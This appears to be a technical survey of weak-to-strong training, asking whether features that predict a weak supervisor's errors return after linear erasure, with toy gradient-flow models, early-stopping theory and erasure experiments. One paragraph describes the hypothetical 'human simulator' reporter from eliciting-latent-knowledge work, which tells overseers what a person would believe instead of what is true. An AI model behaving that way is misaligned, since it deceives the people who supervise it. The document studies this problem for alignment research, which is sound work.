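# Re-emergence of erased features when a student keeps training on weak labels

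## Weak labels, supervisor errors and linear erasure

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable machine-learning model, called the student, on labels from a less capable source, called the weak supervisor, which can be a smaller model or a person. The student has already learned much from pretraining on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning adapts it to one task. The supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, are called weak labels. Researchers study this setup because people may have to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably.

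A weak supervisor's mistakes usually follow a pattern, so a student can fit the weak labels better by learning to predict these mistakes. One possible remedy is to erase the predictive information from the student's representations, the vectors that its layers compute from each input. But using this information still helps the student fit the weak labels, so it may return as training continues. Re-emergence is the return of the erased information, or of its influence on the student's outputs.

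### The weak-to-strong set-up

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the set-up its usual form in experiments at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the true labels of one half of a dataset and took its predictions on the other half as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison they fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on true labels, and the performance of this copy is the strong ceiling. Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), with all three performances measured against true labels on a test set:

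PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with perfect labels. A PGR of 0 means it did only as well as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its supervisor.

In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the supervisor. It named the right category for 56.6% of test images. The strong model was DINO ViT-B/8, a vision model that had learned from images without category labels. They froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its representations (a linear probe). The probe reached 74.9% with true labels, which is its ceiling, and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%. A smaller strong model, with a ceiling of only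 63.7%, reached 60.7% on the same weak labels. Its accuracy was lower, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%. PGR can mislead when students have different ceilings, because it compares each student with its own ceiling.

In the main experiments, which used language models of the GPT-4 family, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. A GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. EleutherAI repeated the language-task experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover.

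### Why a perfect fit has a PGR of zero

A student that reproduces the supervisor's answer on every test input has exactly the supervisor's accuracy, so the numerator of the PGR is zero, however high the ceiling. Fine-tuning pushes towards this outcome because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's predicted probabilities match the weak labels. Burns and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning on unlimited data should end in perfect imitation. Actual students stop short of this because they train on limited data for a few passes, and because the task may be easier for them to learn than the supervisor's errors.

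Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by making the weak labels trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak label as someone's opinion and asked the model for its own. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with roughly 0.2 on the unaltered tasks.

The pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. In a synthetic test, the same researchers built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could match them exactly. These students were little better than their supervisors. When the researchers replaced the patterned mistakes with random ones at the same error rate, students far exceeded the accuracy of their labels. A student cannot generalise random mistakes to new inputs. Which mistakes it can generalise depends on supervisor-error features, meaning anything in its representation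 that helps predict where and how the weak labels are wrong. Ordinary students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, but not all.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised this worry before these experiments, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it predicts what a camera will show, and another part, the reporter, is trained on human answers to answer questions about what is really happening. Training might produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" converts the system's own understanding of the scene into an answer, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. Both can fit the training labels equally well if the labels are all correct, but the human simulator fits better when a person makes a mistake, because it copies the mistake.

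Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistaken labels aside, because the problem of two reporters with identical training loss was already hard. In weak-to-strong training, mistaken labels are normal. Burns and colleagues warn, however, that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be later. Today's strong models may have few ready-made features for imitating small models, whereas future ones will probably represent human judgement very well.

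### Separating the errors from the truth

Erasing whatever predicts the supervisor's errors requires a number that represents the error on each example. The obvious candidate is the difference y_weak − y_true. In a task with two equally common answers, coded +1 and −1, and a supervisor that errs on a fraction ε of examples, the difference is 0 where the supervisor is right. Where it is wrong, the difference is −2 if the truth is +1 and +2 if the truth is −1, so its sign is always opposite to that of the truth. The covariance of the difference with the truth is −2ε, because y_weak·y_true averages 1 − 2ε, y_true² averages 1, and the means contribute nothing since y_true averages zero.

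The residual error removes this overlap. It is

r = y_weak − c·y_true, with c = Cov(y_weak, y_true) / Var(y_true).

Here c is the slope from a least-squares regression of the weak labels on the true ones, so r is uncorrelated with the true labels. In the balanced task, c equals 1 − 2ε. With an error rate ε of 20%, c is 0.6, and r is 0.4·y_true where the weak label is right and −1.6·y_true where it is wrong.

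The choice of target matters because a linear eraser deletes the direction in which the representation X covaries with that target. For the raw difference, this direction is

Cov(X, y_weak − y_true) = Cov(X, r) − 2ε·Cov(X, y_true).

The second term is the truth. If the mistakes are random, so that X carries no linear information about r, an eraser aimed at the raw difference would delete only the linear information about the truth. An eraser aimed at r would correctly leave the representation unchanged.

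The residual error r does not perfectly separate the supervisor's errors from the truth. It is uncorrelated with the true label y_true but not necessarily independent of it, and in the example above, anyone who knew r exactly could determine y_true. Erasing r can also remove some information about y_true when the representation predicts both imperfectly, because the best linear predictions of r and y_true may be correlated even though r and y_true are not.

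### How linear erasure works

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out when a representation is safe from every linear predictor. Let X be the representation and Z the concept to erase, for now a set of classes. X "linearly guards" Z if no predictor of the form b + Mx has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. They proved this equivalent to two conditions that are easy to check:

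- every class has the same mean representation, E[X | Z = j] = E[X];
- every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z.

Equal class means imply guardedness. With a convex loss, replacing the predictions within a class by their average cannot raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, every example receives the same averaged prediction, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to M must be zero there, which forces the class means to be equal. The covariance condition follows from the identity Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)·(E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]), which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

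The residual error is a number rather than a class, so the guarantee is narrower. Zero covariance rules out any gain from linear prediction only under squared error. Treating the four combinations of true and weak label as classes would restore the wider guarantee, but this is impractical because equal means across all four would also erase the true label.

Many linear edits produce zero covariance. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representation least, in mean squared distance. For a representation x with mean μ the edit is

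x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

and it has three steps.

1. Whiten. Subtract the mean and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X (a pseudoinverse where that matrix is singular). All directions in which the data vary now have equal variance and no correlation with one another.
2. Project. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies in the directions correlated with Z.
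3. Unwhiten. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, returns that part to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from x.

For a single number such as r the formula becomes simpler. Write a for the vector Cov(X, r) and S for the covariance matrix of X. Then

x′ = x − a·[aᵀS⁺(x − μ)] / [aᵀS⁺a].

The first bracket is the best linear prediction of r from x, apart from a constant. LEACE subtracts the vector a, scaled in proportion to that prediction, and the representation loses one dimension.

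A four-point example from the same paper shows how whitening helps. Let X₁ and Z each be +1 or −1 at random, independently, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z, so the crude remedy sets X₂ to zero, which produces a mean squared change of 2. But X₂ also contains X₁, which is independent of Z. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which removes Z just as completely with a mean squared change of 1.

The method also works on real representations. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, a language model, computes for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. This is encouraging for weak labels, where the aim is also to remove one feature and keep a correlated one. But the model was frozen, and no later training rewarded it for recovering gender.

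### What the guarantee leaves open

A nonlinear predictor may still succeed. Suppose the student represents the true answer y_true in one direction and a flag h in another, where h is 1 on examples the supervisor gets wrong and 0 elsewhere. If mistakes are equally common in both classes, neither y_true nor h covaries with r, so LEACE leaves both in place. Because y_weak = y_true·(1 − 2h), a later layer that can multiply the two features can reproduce every weak label, including the mistakes. The flag could be as simple as a feature for "this question is hard".

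Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient-based training would get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. They conjectured that no tractable edit can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution from which the means and covariances were computed. An eraser fitted on one set of inputs can leave linear information in another, and one fitted on a small sample erases only approximately outside that sample. Changes inside the network can have the same effect. Belrose and colleagues point out that an edit at one layer shifts the representations at all later layers. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited network may therefore fail when applied together, so their procedure for erasing at every layer fits them in sequence. Fine-tuning also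 shifts representations, by changing the weights that compute them.

### Three meanings of "erasing once"

One-shot erasure means fitting and applying an erasure once, before fine-tuning on weak labels. The term covers three operations, which differ greatly in how much freedom the student has to undo them.

The weakest method is to zero weights, or more generally to edit them so that the network no longer computes or uses the erased direction. This sets only the starting point for training, because the weights remain trainable and the first gradient step can make them nonzero again.

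A fixed projection is harder to undo because it is part of the network and training cannot alter it. It always removes the component along the deleted direction at that point in the network. But training can still change the earlier layers, which may come to encode the same information along directions that the projection does not remove.

Editing the inputs is the strictest of the three, because the eraser acts on the data before the student sees them and no trainable layer lies upstream. If the inputs are frozen representations and the student is a linear probe, a least-squares fit to r on the fitting distribution cannot beat a constant. A deep network can still use nonlinear information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) applied LEACE to three image datasets, erasing the image's class, and trained networks on the result. Erasure slowed learning and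 raised the final loss for every architecture, but the networks still learned to some degree from nonlinear information in the pixels. Those networks were trained to predict the erased concept itself, whereas weak labels are mostly correct, so a student trained on weak labels is presumably under less pressure to recover what was erased. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a network can recover than of what a student would recover.

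Quirke and Belrose also found that editing each image according to its own class can add class information to the data. With one such method, which equalised the means and covariances of all classes, some modern networks learned slowly for about 16 epochs and then reached a lower loss than on unedited images. An eraser for residual errors should therefore apply the same map to every example, as the standard LEACE formula does.

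All of these operations need some examples with true labels, because r contains y_true. The need is smaller than it may look. The mean and covariance of X require no labels at all, and

Cov(X, r) = Cov(X, y_weak) − c·Cov(X, y_true),

where the first term requires only weak labels. A trusted sample has to supply c and Cov(X, y_true), and once fitted, the eraser applies to unlabelled examples. In experiments such a sample is easy to get, but on tasks beyond human judgement it may not exist. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion about weak-to-strong training in general: checking that a student has generalised well takes a signal more reliable than the weak supervision. A fair test of erasure must also give the same trusted labels to its rivals, since a student could simply train on them.

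There are three positions on how to handle a supervisor-error feature. The first is to erase it once, before training, on the view that the student will then learn the task before it relearns the mistakes, if it relearns them at all. The second is to erase it throughout training, updating the eraser as fine-tuning changes the representations. The third is to change the labels, the loss or the data, on the view that the student will learn the errors some other way if reproducing them still lowers the loss.

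## How training on weak labels can bring an erased feature back

Gradient descent adjusts each of the student's weights to fit the weak labels better, which can bring back an erased supervisor-error feature. An example student with only two features shows how fast the feature returns and which kinds of erasure stop it. The numbers in the example are illustrative, not estimates for real models.

### A student with two features

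Let the weak label be y = t + b·s. Here t is the truth, with variance 1, and s is a supervisor-error feature with variance λ = 0.1 that is uncorrelated with t. Both average zero, and b = 0.5. The slope c is then 1, the residual error r is b·s, and the supervisor's mean squared error is b²λ = 0.025. The student predicts f = w_t·t + w_s·s, and training minimises

L = ½·E[(y − f)²] = ½·[(1 − w_t)² + λ(b − w_s)²].

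Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. It changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. With τ as the training time,

dw_t/dτ = 1 − w_t and dw_s/dτ = λ(b − w_s).

Starting from zero weights, the solution is

w_t = 1 − e^(−τ) and w_s = b(1 − e^(−λτ)).

The student learns the truth, t, ten times as fast as the error feature because t has ten times the variance. The student's squared error against the truth is (1 − w_t)² + λw_s². The table also gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), computed from squared errors as in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A student trained on true labels would reach an error of zero.

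| Training time τ | w_t | w_s | Squared error against the truth | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0 |

The student's error is lowest near τ = 4 and then rises towards the supervisor's error. At the start, the supervisor's errors account for about 2% of the loss on weak labels. By τ = 4 they account for 97% of the remaining loss, so from then on the student can improve its fit almost only by learning them. The loss on weak labels falls throughout, so a validation set with weak labels would not show that the student had begun to get worse.

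The same argument holds for any feature φ that the student could start using. Under squared loss, the slope of the loss at zero weight is −E[φ·(y − f)], so the feature gains weight whenever it correlates with y − f, the part of the weak label that the student has not fitted. Once the student predicts the true labels, that part is the supervisor's error.

### Zeroing the weight once

Suppose pretraining left the student with a weight w₀ on s, and someone sets it to zero before fine-tuning but leaves it free to change. The weight then grows back along the curve in the table. Without the erasure, it would be larger by w₀·e^(−λτ) at time τ. This difference is the erasure's only effect, and it shrinks to 67% of its initial size by τ = 4 and 5% by τ = 30. The weight grows back at rate λ(b − w_s), which is highest just after the erasure. One-shot erasure can therefore help if training is short,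 but a long run cancels nearly all of its effect.

### Erasing the residual error from a frozen representation

Now freeze the student's representation X, erase r from it, and train only a linear head, meaning a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the components of X. Since y_weak = c·y_true + r and the erasure makes Cov(X, r) zero,

Cov(X, y_weak) = c·Cov(X, y_true).

A least-squares head has weights S⁺·Cov(X, y), where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix of X. The head fitted to weak labels is therefore exactly c times the head fitted to true labels. The same holds throughout gradient flow from zero, because the weights at any time are a linear function of Cov(X, y), so the erased feature does not return however long training lasts. In the two-feature example, the eraser deletes s, and the student's error falls to zero instead of rising to 0.025.

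The comparison can use an eraser other than the one from *LEACE*, but the choice affects how much of the truth remains, because both heads use the erased representation and lose whatever part of the truth the eraser removed.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) provides a way to weigh that loss. It studies students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, which includes least-squares heads on a frozen representation. The squared error of such a head, fully trained, is the sum of the part of the truth that it cannot represent and the part of the supervisor's error that it can, so supervisor errors that it cannot represent do no harm. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest supervisor error. When c is 1,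 erasing r removes the inherited error completely but may add to the truth that the student cannot represent. Erasure lowers the student's total error if the added loss is smaller than the error it removes.

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, leads to the same conclusion. They prove that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. In the example, the student with s available fits the weak labels perfectly, so its misfit and its gain over the supervisor are both zero. With s erased, both are 0.025. The theorem assumes squared loss, a fixed representation and a head trained to its optimum within a convex class that can express the truth. An undertrained student can have a large misfit and no gain. At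 τ = 1, for example, the two-feature student has a misfit of 0.156 and is much less accurate than its supervisor.

### A fixed projection above layers that still train

Full fine-tuning also trains the layers below the eraser. Suppose that these layers, the encoder, compute X = u·t + v·s, where u and v are trainable vectors. A fixed projection P follows, and then a head with fixed weights a. The student's weight on the error feature is now w_s = aᵀPv. At the start Pv = 0, so the erasure is perfect. Gradient flow changes v by

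dv/dτ = λ(b − w_s)·Pᵀa,

and so w_s grows at the rate

dw_s/dτ = |Pᵀa|²·λ·(b − w_s).

This is the equation for a student with nothing erased, multiplied by |Pᵀa|². If that factor is 1, the feature returns on exactly the curve in the table.

In a two-dimensional example, the encoder holds t in its first coordinate and s in its second, P deletes the second, and the head reads the first. The second coordinate never changes during training, because the projection blocks its gradient. The first moves from t towards the weak label, t + 0.5·s. The encoder now has a new copy of s in the direction that the head was already using for the truth.

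Choosing a different head cannot prevent this. The weight on the truth grows at the rate |Pᵀa|²·(1 − w_t), and the growth rate of the weight on s has the same factor |Pᵀa|², so any head that lets the encoder learn the truth also lets it learn s. Training the head as well changes the speed, but the loss is still lowest at w_s = b. Refitting the eraser would remove the new copy of s, which is the reason for erasing repeatedly.

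The trainable case resembles the frozen one. Wu and colleagues justify linear models of fine-tuning on the grounds that very wide networks train like linear models on fixed features, and that earlier work found this roughly true when fine-tuning language models. These features are the gradients of the output with respect to every trainable weight. For erasure to last as it does in the frozen case, r would have to be uncorrelated with all of these gradients, and erasing r from one layer does not achieve that. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient for one of the encoder's weights is s itself.

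### Early stopping in theories of weak-to-strong learning

The table suggests a simpler remedy than erasure, which is to stop at τ = 4. Theorists have studied early stopping in detail, in students from which nothing has been erased. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, model both supervisor and student as two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second layer trains. The supervisor's network is narrow and the student's very wide. Trained by gradient flow from zero on unlimited data, the student at time τ is

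f(x) = Σ_k (1 − e^(−ψ_k τ))·⟨supervisor, e_k⟩·e_k(x).

The functions e_k are fixed patterns over the inputs, the bracket is the amount of each pattern in the supervisor's labels, and ψ_k is how fast the student learns it. The two-feature example is the case with two patterns and speeds of 1 and λ. Early stopping is essential here because, given enough time, the student copies every pattern, including the supervisor's mistakes.

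Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the error of the same kind of student at every stopping time. One part of the error falls as the student learns the truth, while another rises as it fits the quirks of the supervisor's random features. If the supervisor's network is wide enough to learn every part of the truth, stopping works after the student has learned the part that takes longest, but before it reaches the patterns at the edge of the supervisor's capacity, where the supervisor's mistakes are concentrated.

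Whenever training stops, the student's error is at best on the order of the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.01 could train a student with an error of about 0.0001 (the truth has variance 1). This limit exists because the supervisor's labels understate every part of the truth somewhat, and the student cannot restore what they lack. The two-feature example has no such limit because its weak labels contain the truth in full. These results rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked in simulations but did not prove.

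An explicit penalty on large weights has a similar effect to early stopping, and the effect persists as training continues. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, a student can compensate for a supervisor that was penalised too little. In the two-feature example, the best ridge penalty gives an error of about 0.013 however long training lasts. That is four times the error at the best stopping time, but only about half the supervisor's. The paper also shows that a student can outperform its supervisor when its penalty falls on the right directions. A very heavy penalty on s alone would in effect erase s throughout training.

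### Errors that the student learns as fast as the truth

Early stopping keeps the features a student learns quickly and leaves out those it learns slowly, so it works only if the student learns the supervisor's errors slowly. In the random-feature theories it does, because the supervisor's mistakes come from its limited width. Wu and colleagues reach a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, where the student filters out the noise left over from the supervisor's own training. Neither result models a human supervisor with a consistent misconception. A student that already represents such a misconception clearly after pretraining might learn to reproduce it very quickly.

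In the example, raising λ to 1 and lowering b to 0.158 leaves the supervisor's error unchanged at 0.025, but the student now learns t and s at the same speed. Its lowest error at any time is then 0.0244, only slightly below the supervisor's.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor with a systematic bias and reach a pessimistic conclusion. They model fine-tuning as regression on the weak labels with a pull of strength η towards the pretrained model. The student's expected squared error is then at least

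[1/(1 + η)]²·(supervisor's squared bias) + [η/(1 + η)]²·(pretrained model's squared bias).

With no pull, the student inherits the supervisor's full bias. With η = 1, it keeps a quarter of each squared bias, and no value of η removes both biases. Because the inputs in this model vary equally in every direction, the pull cannot reduce how much of the bias the student learns without also reducing how much of the truth it learns. The disagreement with the more optimistic theories is therefore largely about whether the supervisor's errors lie in directions that the student learns slowly. If the weak labels are noisy but unbiased, a student with no pull is right on average and only needs more data.

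The student can also learn parts of the truth slowly. If the example has a second true component with the same variance as s, and the weak labels include it, the student learns it at the same speed as the errors. The best stopping time then moves from about 4 to about 16, and the lowest error rises to 0.020, only a fifth below the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette prove that such conflicts occur in their networks too. In one case, the supervisor is wide enough to learn both components of the truth, and either component alone would allow the full quadratic improvement. No stopping time achieves that improvement for the mixture, because by the time the student has learned the small, slow component, it has also copied errors on the large one.

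Erasure selects features by their correlation with the residual error, whereas early stopping selects them by how quickly the student learns them. Erasure could therefore remove an error feature that the student learns quickly, or keep a part of the truth that it learns slowly, and early stopping could do neither. But both methods need some true labels. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors' predictions and resulting students. A student trained on one supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which world is the real one. The two-feature example has the same ambiguity. If the truth were t + 0.5·s, the weak labels would be the same but perfectly correct, and erasing s would make the student less accurate.

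### Correlated features, other losses and limited data

The example assumes that s is uncorrelated with the truth. If the correlation is 0.5, w_s initially grows at a rate of about 0.21 instead of 0.05, because the student uses s as a proxy for the truth it has not yet learned. An erased feature that correlates with the truth returns fastest at the start, when early stopping cannot prevent it. The result for a frozen representation does not depend on the assumption, because r is by definition uncorrelated with the truth even when s is not.

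That result also holds for cross-entropy if the head is linear, because the loss then depends on the labels only through their average and their covariance with X. In the balanced two-class task, if the supervisor errs at the same rate ε on both classes, training on weak labels after r is erased is identical to training on true labels that give the correct class a probability of 1 − ε, so the head learns nothing about where the supervisor errs. A nonlinear head has no such guarantee, since it could combine the truth with a feature that flags the supervisor's mistakes.

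Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a nonlinear student trained with a cross-entropy-type loss on a limited number of examples. Their inputs contain easy signals, hard signals and noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can do no better than guess when an input contains only hard signals. The student has a layer of nonlinear units and can in principle classify every input correctly. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, there is an early stopping time at which the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled. The student learns the hard signals from inputs that also contain an easy one, because the supervisor labels most of these correctly.

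In Oh and colleagues' simulation with 20,000 examples, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. The student became almost perfect on new inputs and then got worse as training continued, which agrees with the rise in error after τ = 4. Burns and colleagues saw signs of the same overfitting in language models. The cause in the simulation may be partly different from that in the linear example, where w_t stays at 1 and only s does damage. Oh and colleagues suggest that correctly labelled examples contribute little to the gradient once their network is confident about them, so the mislabelled ones dominate it and the student may forget signals it had learned. They observed the decline but have not proved that it must happen.

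With less data, a student can fit the mistakes without learning anything general about them. In the simulation with 2,000 examples, the student reproduced its weak labels and still beat the supervisor on new inputs, because it had memorised the noise in individual examples. With 75 examples it also fitted every label, but it did no better than the supervisor. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a similar split for a different model with more parameters than examples, in which the student either generalises or guesses at random. A student that reproduces the supervisor's mistakes on its training examples has therefore not necessarily regained the erased feature. A test for re-emergence has to use new inputs, whose labels the student cannot have memorised.

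## The case for erasing once before fine-tuning

Erasing a feature once can be enough because the feature only has to stay erased until fine-tuning ends, and fine-tuning is usually short. Burns and colleagues made two passes over the data for their language tasks, five for chess puzzles and one for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. In the two-feature example, starting the weight on the error feature at zero instead of 0.5 raises the share of the performance gap recovered by τ = 4 from zero to 88%.

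Erasing a feature once before fine-tuning works in a real student only if erasure makes the feature slow to relearn and the student learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If both conditions hold, it is also the remedy that takes the least work, because it needs only one fitted eraser and no change to the training procedure.

### How much linear erasure slows learning

Quirke and Belrose provide the most direct evidence that erasure slows learning. Their work builds on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple statistics of their data, such as the average image of each class, before more complicated ones. LEACE makes the class averages equal, so a network has to rely on statistics that it would normally learn later. If fine-tuning stops before the student has learned those, the student doesn't recover the erased information.

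They erased the class from three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On each dataset they trained plain feedforward networks and LeNet, an early convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern image classifiers, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged results over five random seeds.

Quirke and Belrose's main measure was description length, the area under a curve of validation loss against the number of training images. A network with a larger description length needs more examples to learn the task. LEACE increased it for every architecture and dataset, by roughly the same amount in each architecture. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce description length, which Quirke and Belrose take to suggest that erasure would slow learning even in infinitely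 wide networks. This is encouraging for one-shot erasure because students are large.

But the slowdown is modest. The table gives description lengths from a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in which every pixel position was first rescaled to have the same mean and variance. It also includes QLEACE, a stronger eraser.

| Network | Unedited images | After LEACE | After QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
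| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE added 19% for the feedforward network, 17% for LeNet, 10% for Swin V2 and 2% for ConvNeXt V2. The 2% is less than the reported uncertainty. ConvNeXt V2 also needed the fewest examples on unedited images, so in this test erasure slowed the most efficient learner the least.

These image networks learned from edited data from scratch, so the result is only limited evidence about a pretrained student. Pretraining turns complicated patterns in the input into simple directions in the representation. A pretrained student may therefore already compute, at another layer or in another form, the statistics that the image networks had to learn slowly. That would shorten the delay, while the weaker pressure from mostly correct weak labels would lengthen it. The experiment makes a delay in a pretrained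 student plausible but doesn't show how long it would be.

### Why a stronger eraser backfired

A stronger eraser might delay re-emergence longer. After LEACE, a student can still multiply the true answer by a flag for the supervisor's mistakes. That product is a quadratic function of the representation, so an eraser that blocks all quadratic predictors would prevent the student from using it. Quirke and Belrose prove that this requires every class to have the same mean and covariance matrix. QLEACE meets this requirement with the smallest possible change to the data by applying a different map to each class.

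These separate maps are also its weakness. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the unedited images all lie inside the same box. Each map stretches and skews the box differently, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognise the class from the resulting shape. When ConvNeXt V2 did this, its description length fell to a third of its value on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Even feedforward networks with two or three layers exploited the added information on CIFARNet.

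Editing each example according to its own residual error would carry the same risk. It would also require the true label of every training example, which would make the weak labels unnecessary.

Quirke and Belrose tried two approximate methods that avoid this leak. One applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the classes' variances differ most, treating every image alike. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They suspected that deleting high-variance directions helps networks the way data augmentation does, but a follow-up test was inconclusive. The other method adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the class means and covariances nearly match. It slowed learning in every architecture, but it produces only a set of edited images, not a function that can be applied to new inputs. For a student that has to handle new inputs, LEACE remains the most dependable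 of these erasers, although the student can still learn the erased feature from nonlinear information.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

The other half of the argument is that a pretrained student learns a task more readily than it learns its supervisor's mistakes. The main evidence comes from Burns and colleagues (2023), who compared students of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong, larger students gave the supervisor's answer less often than smaller ones did. This was unexpected, because larger models have more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. If that is right, a supervisor-error feature would return slowly.

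Another possible explanation is that larger students have already learned more of the right answers before fine-tuning starts, so they would agree less with the supervisor's mistakes even if they picked up error features as quickly as smaller students.

Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes on true labels, using the students' final-layer activations. On the pretrained models, the probes averaged 72% accuracy over a subset of the language tasks. After the models had trained on weak labels, new probes reached 78%. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%, so training on weak labels closed 60% of the gap. It made the true labels easier to predict linearly from the activations, even though some of the weak labels were wrong.

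This supports erasing once, because it suggests that weak labels strengthen the student's representation of the truth before the erased features re-emerge. But the representation of the supervisor's errors may also have become more linear. A probe for the residual error, trained before and after fine-tuning, would show whether it had. Burns and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on misleading cues, in which models fine-tuned on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. So a model's outputs can copy the supervisor even when the truth is readable in its final layer.

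### Overfitting before the first pass is over

The same experiments contain the strongest evidence against one-shot erasure. On the task of predicting people's preferences, students far more capable than their supervisors often improved at first, then started getting worse well before the end of the first pass through the data. Every example is new during a first pass, so the students cannot have been memorising individual labels. They were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new inputs, as they would if an erased error feature returned. Students closer in capability to their supervisors usually improved throughout.

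To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues found when each student was most accurate by true labels. On the preference task, stopping there raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping based on a validation set of weak labels. Stopping based on weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the available gain. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Even so, students learned a harmful amount of error in one or two passes, and they had no erased feature to recover.

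Agreement between student and supervisor points the same way. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, p the share of its correct answers that the student repeats and q the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

agreement = a·p + (1 − a)·q.

If the student repeated none of the supervisor's mistakes, q would be zero and agreement could not exceed a, the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that agreement often exceeded a by a noticeable margin in all three kinds of task. A student that repeats some mistakes can still be more accurate than its supervisor. With two possible answers, the student's accuracy is a·p + (1 − a)(1 − q). If a is 0.70, p is 0.95 and q is 0.40, the student repeats 40% of the supervisor's mistakes and agrees with it 78.5% of the time, but is correct 84.5% of the time.

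The decline during training is compatible with the lower agreement of larger students. A large student starts with more correct knowledge, so it can lose more of it through imitation and may still end up with fewer copied mistakes than a small student. This complicates the case for one-shot erasure, because weak-to-strong training is meant for wide capability gaps, and those are also the cases where overfitting set in during the first pass.

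### Which errors come back quickly

How quickly a student learns the supervisor's errors depends on the type of error. In Burns and colleagues' synthetic test, students copied patterned mistakes but not random ones.

A test with both random and patterned errors separates their effects. The researchers took a linear supervisor that used only 300 components of a model's representation of science questions, and randomly flipped some of its labels. A student with access to all the components ended up close to the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors but kept the patterned ones. So plain training already removes random errors, and erasure is needed only for patterned ones.

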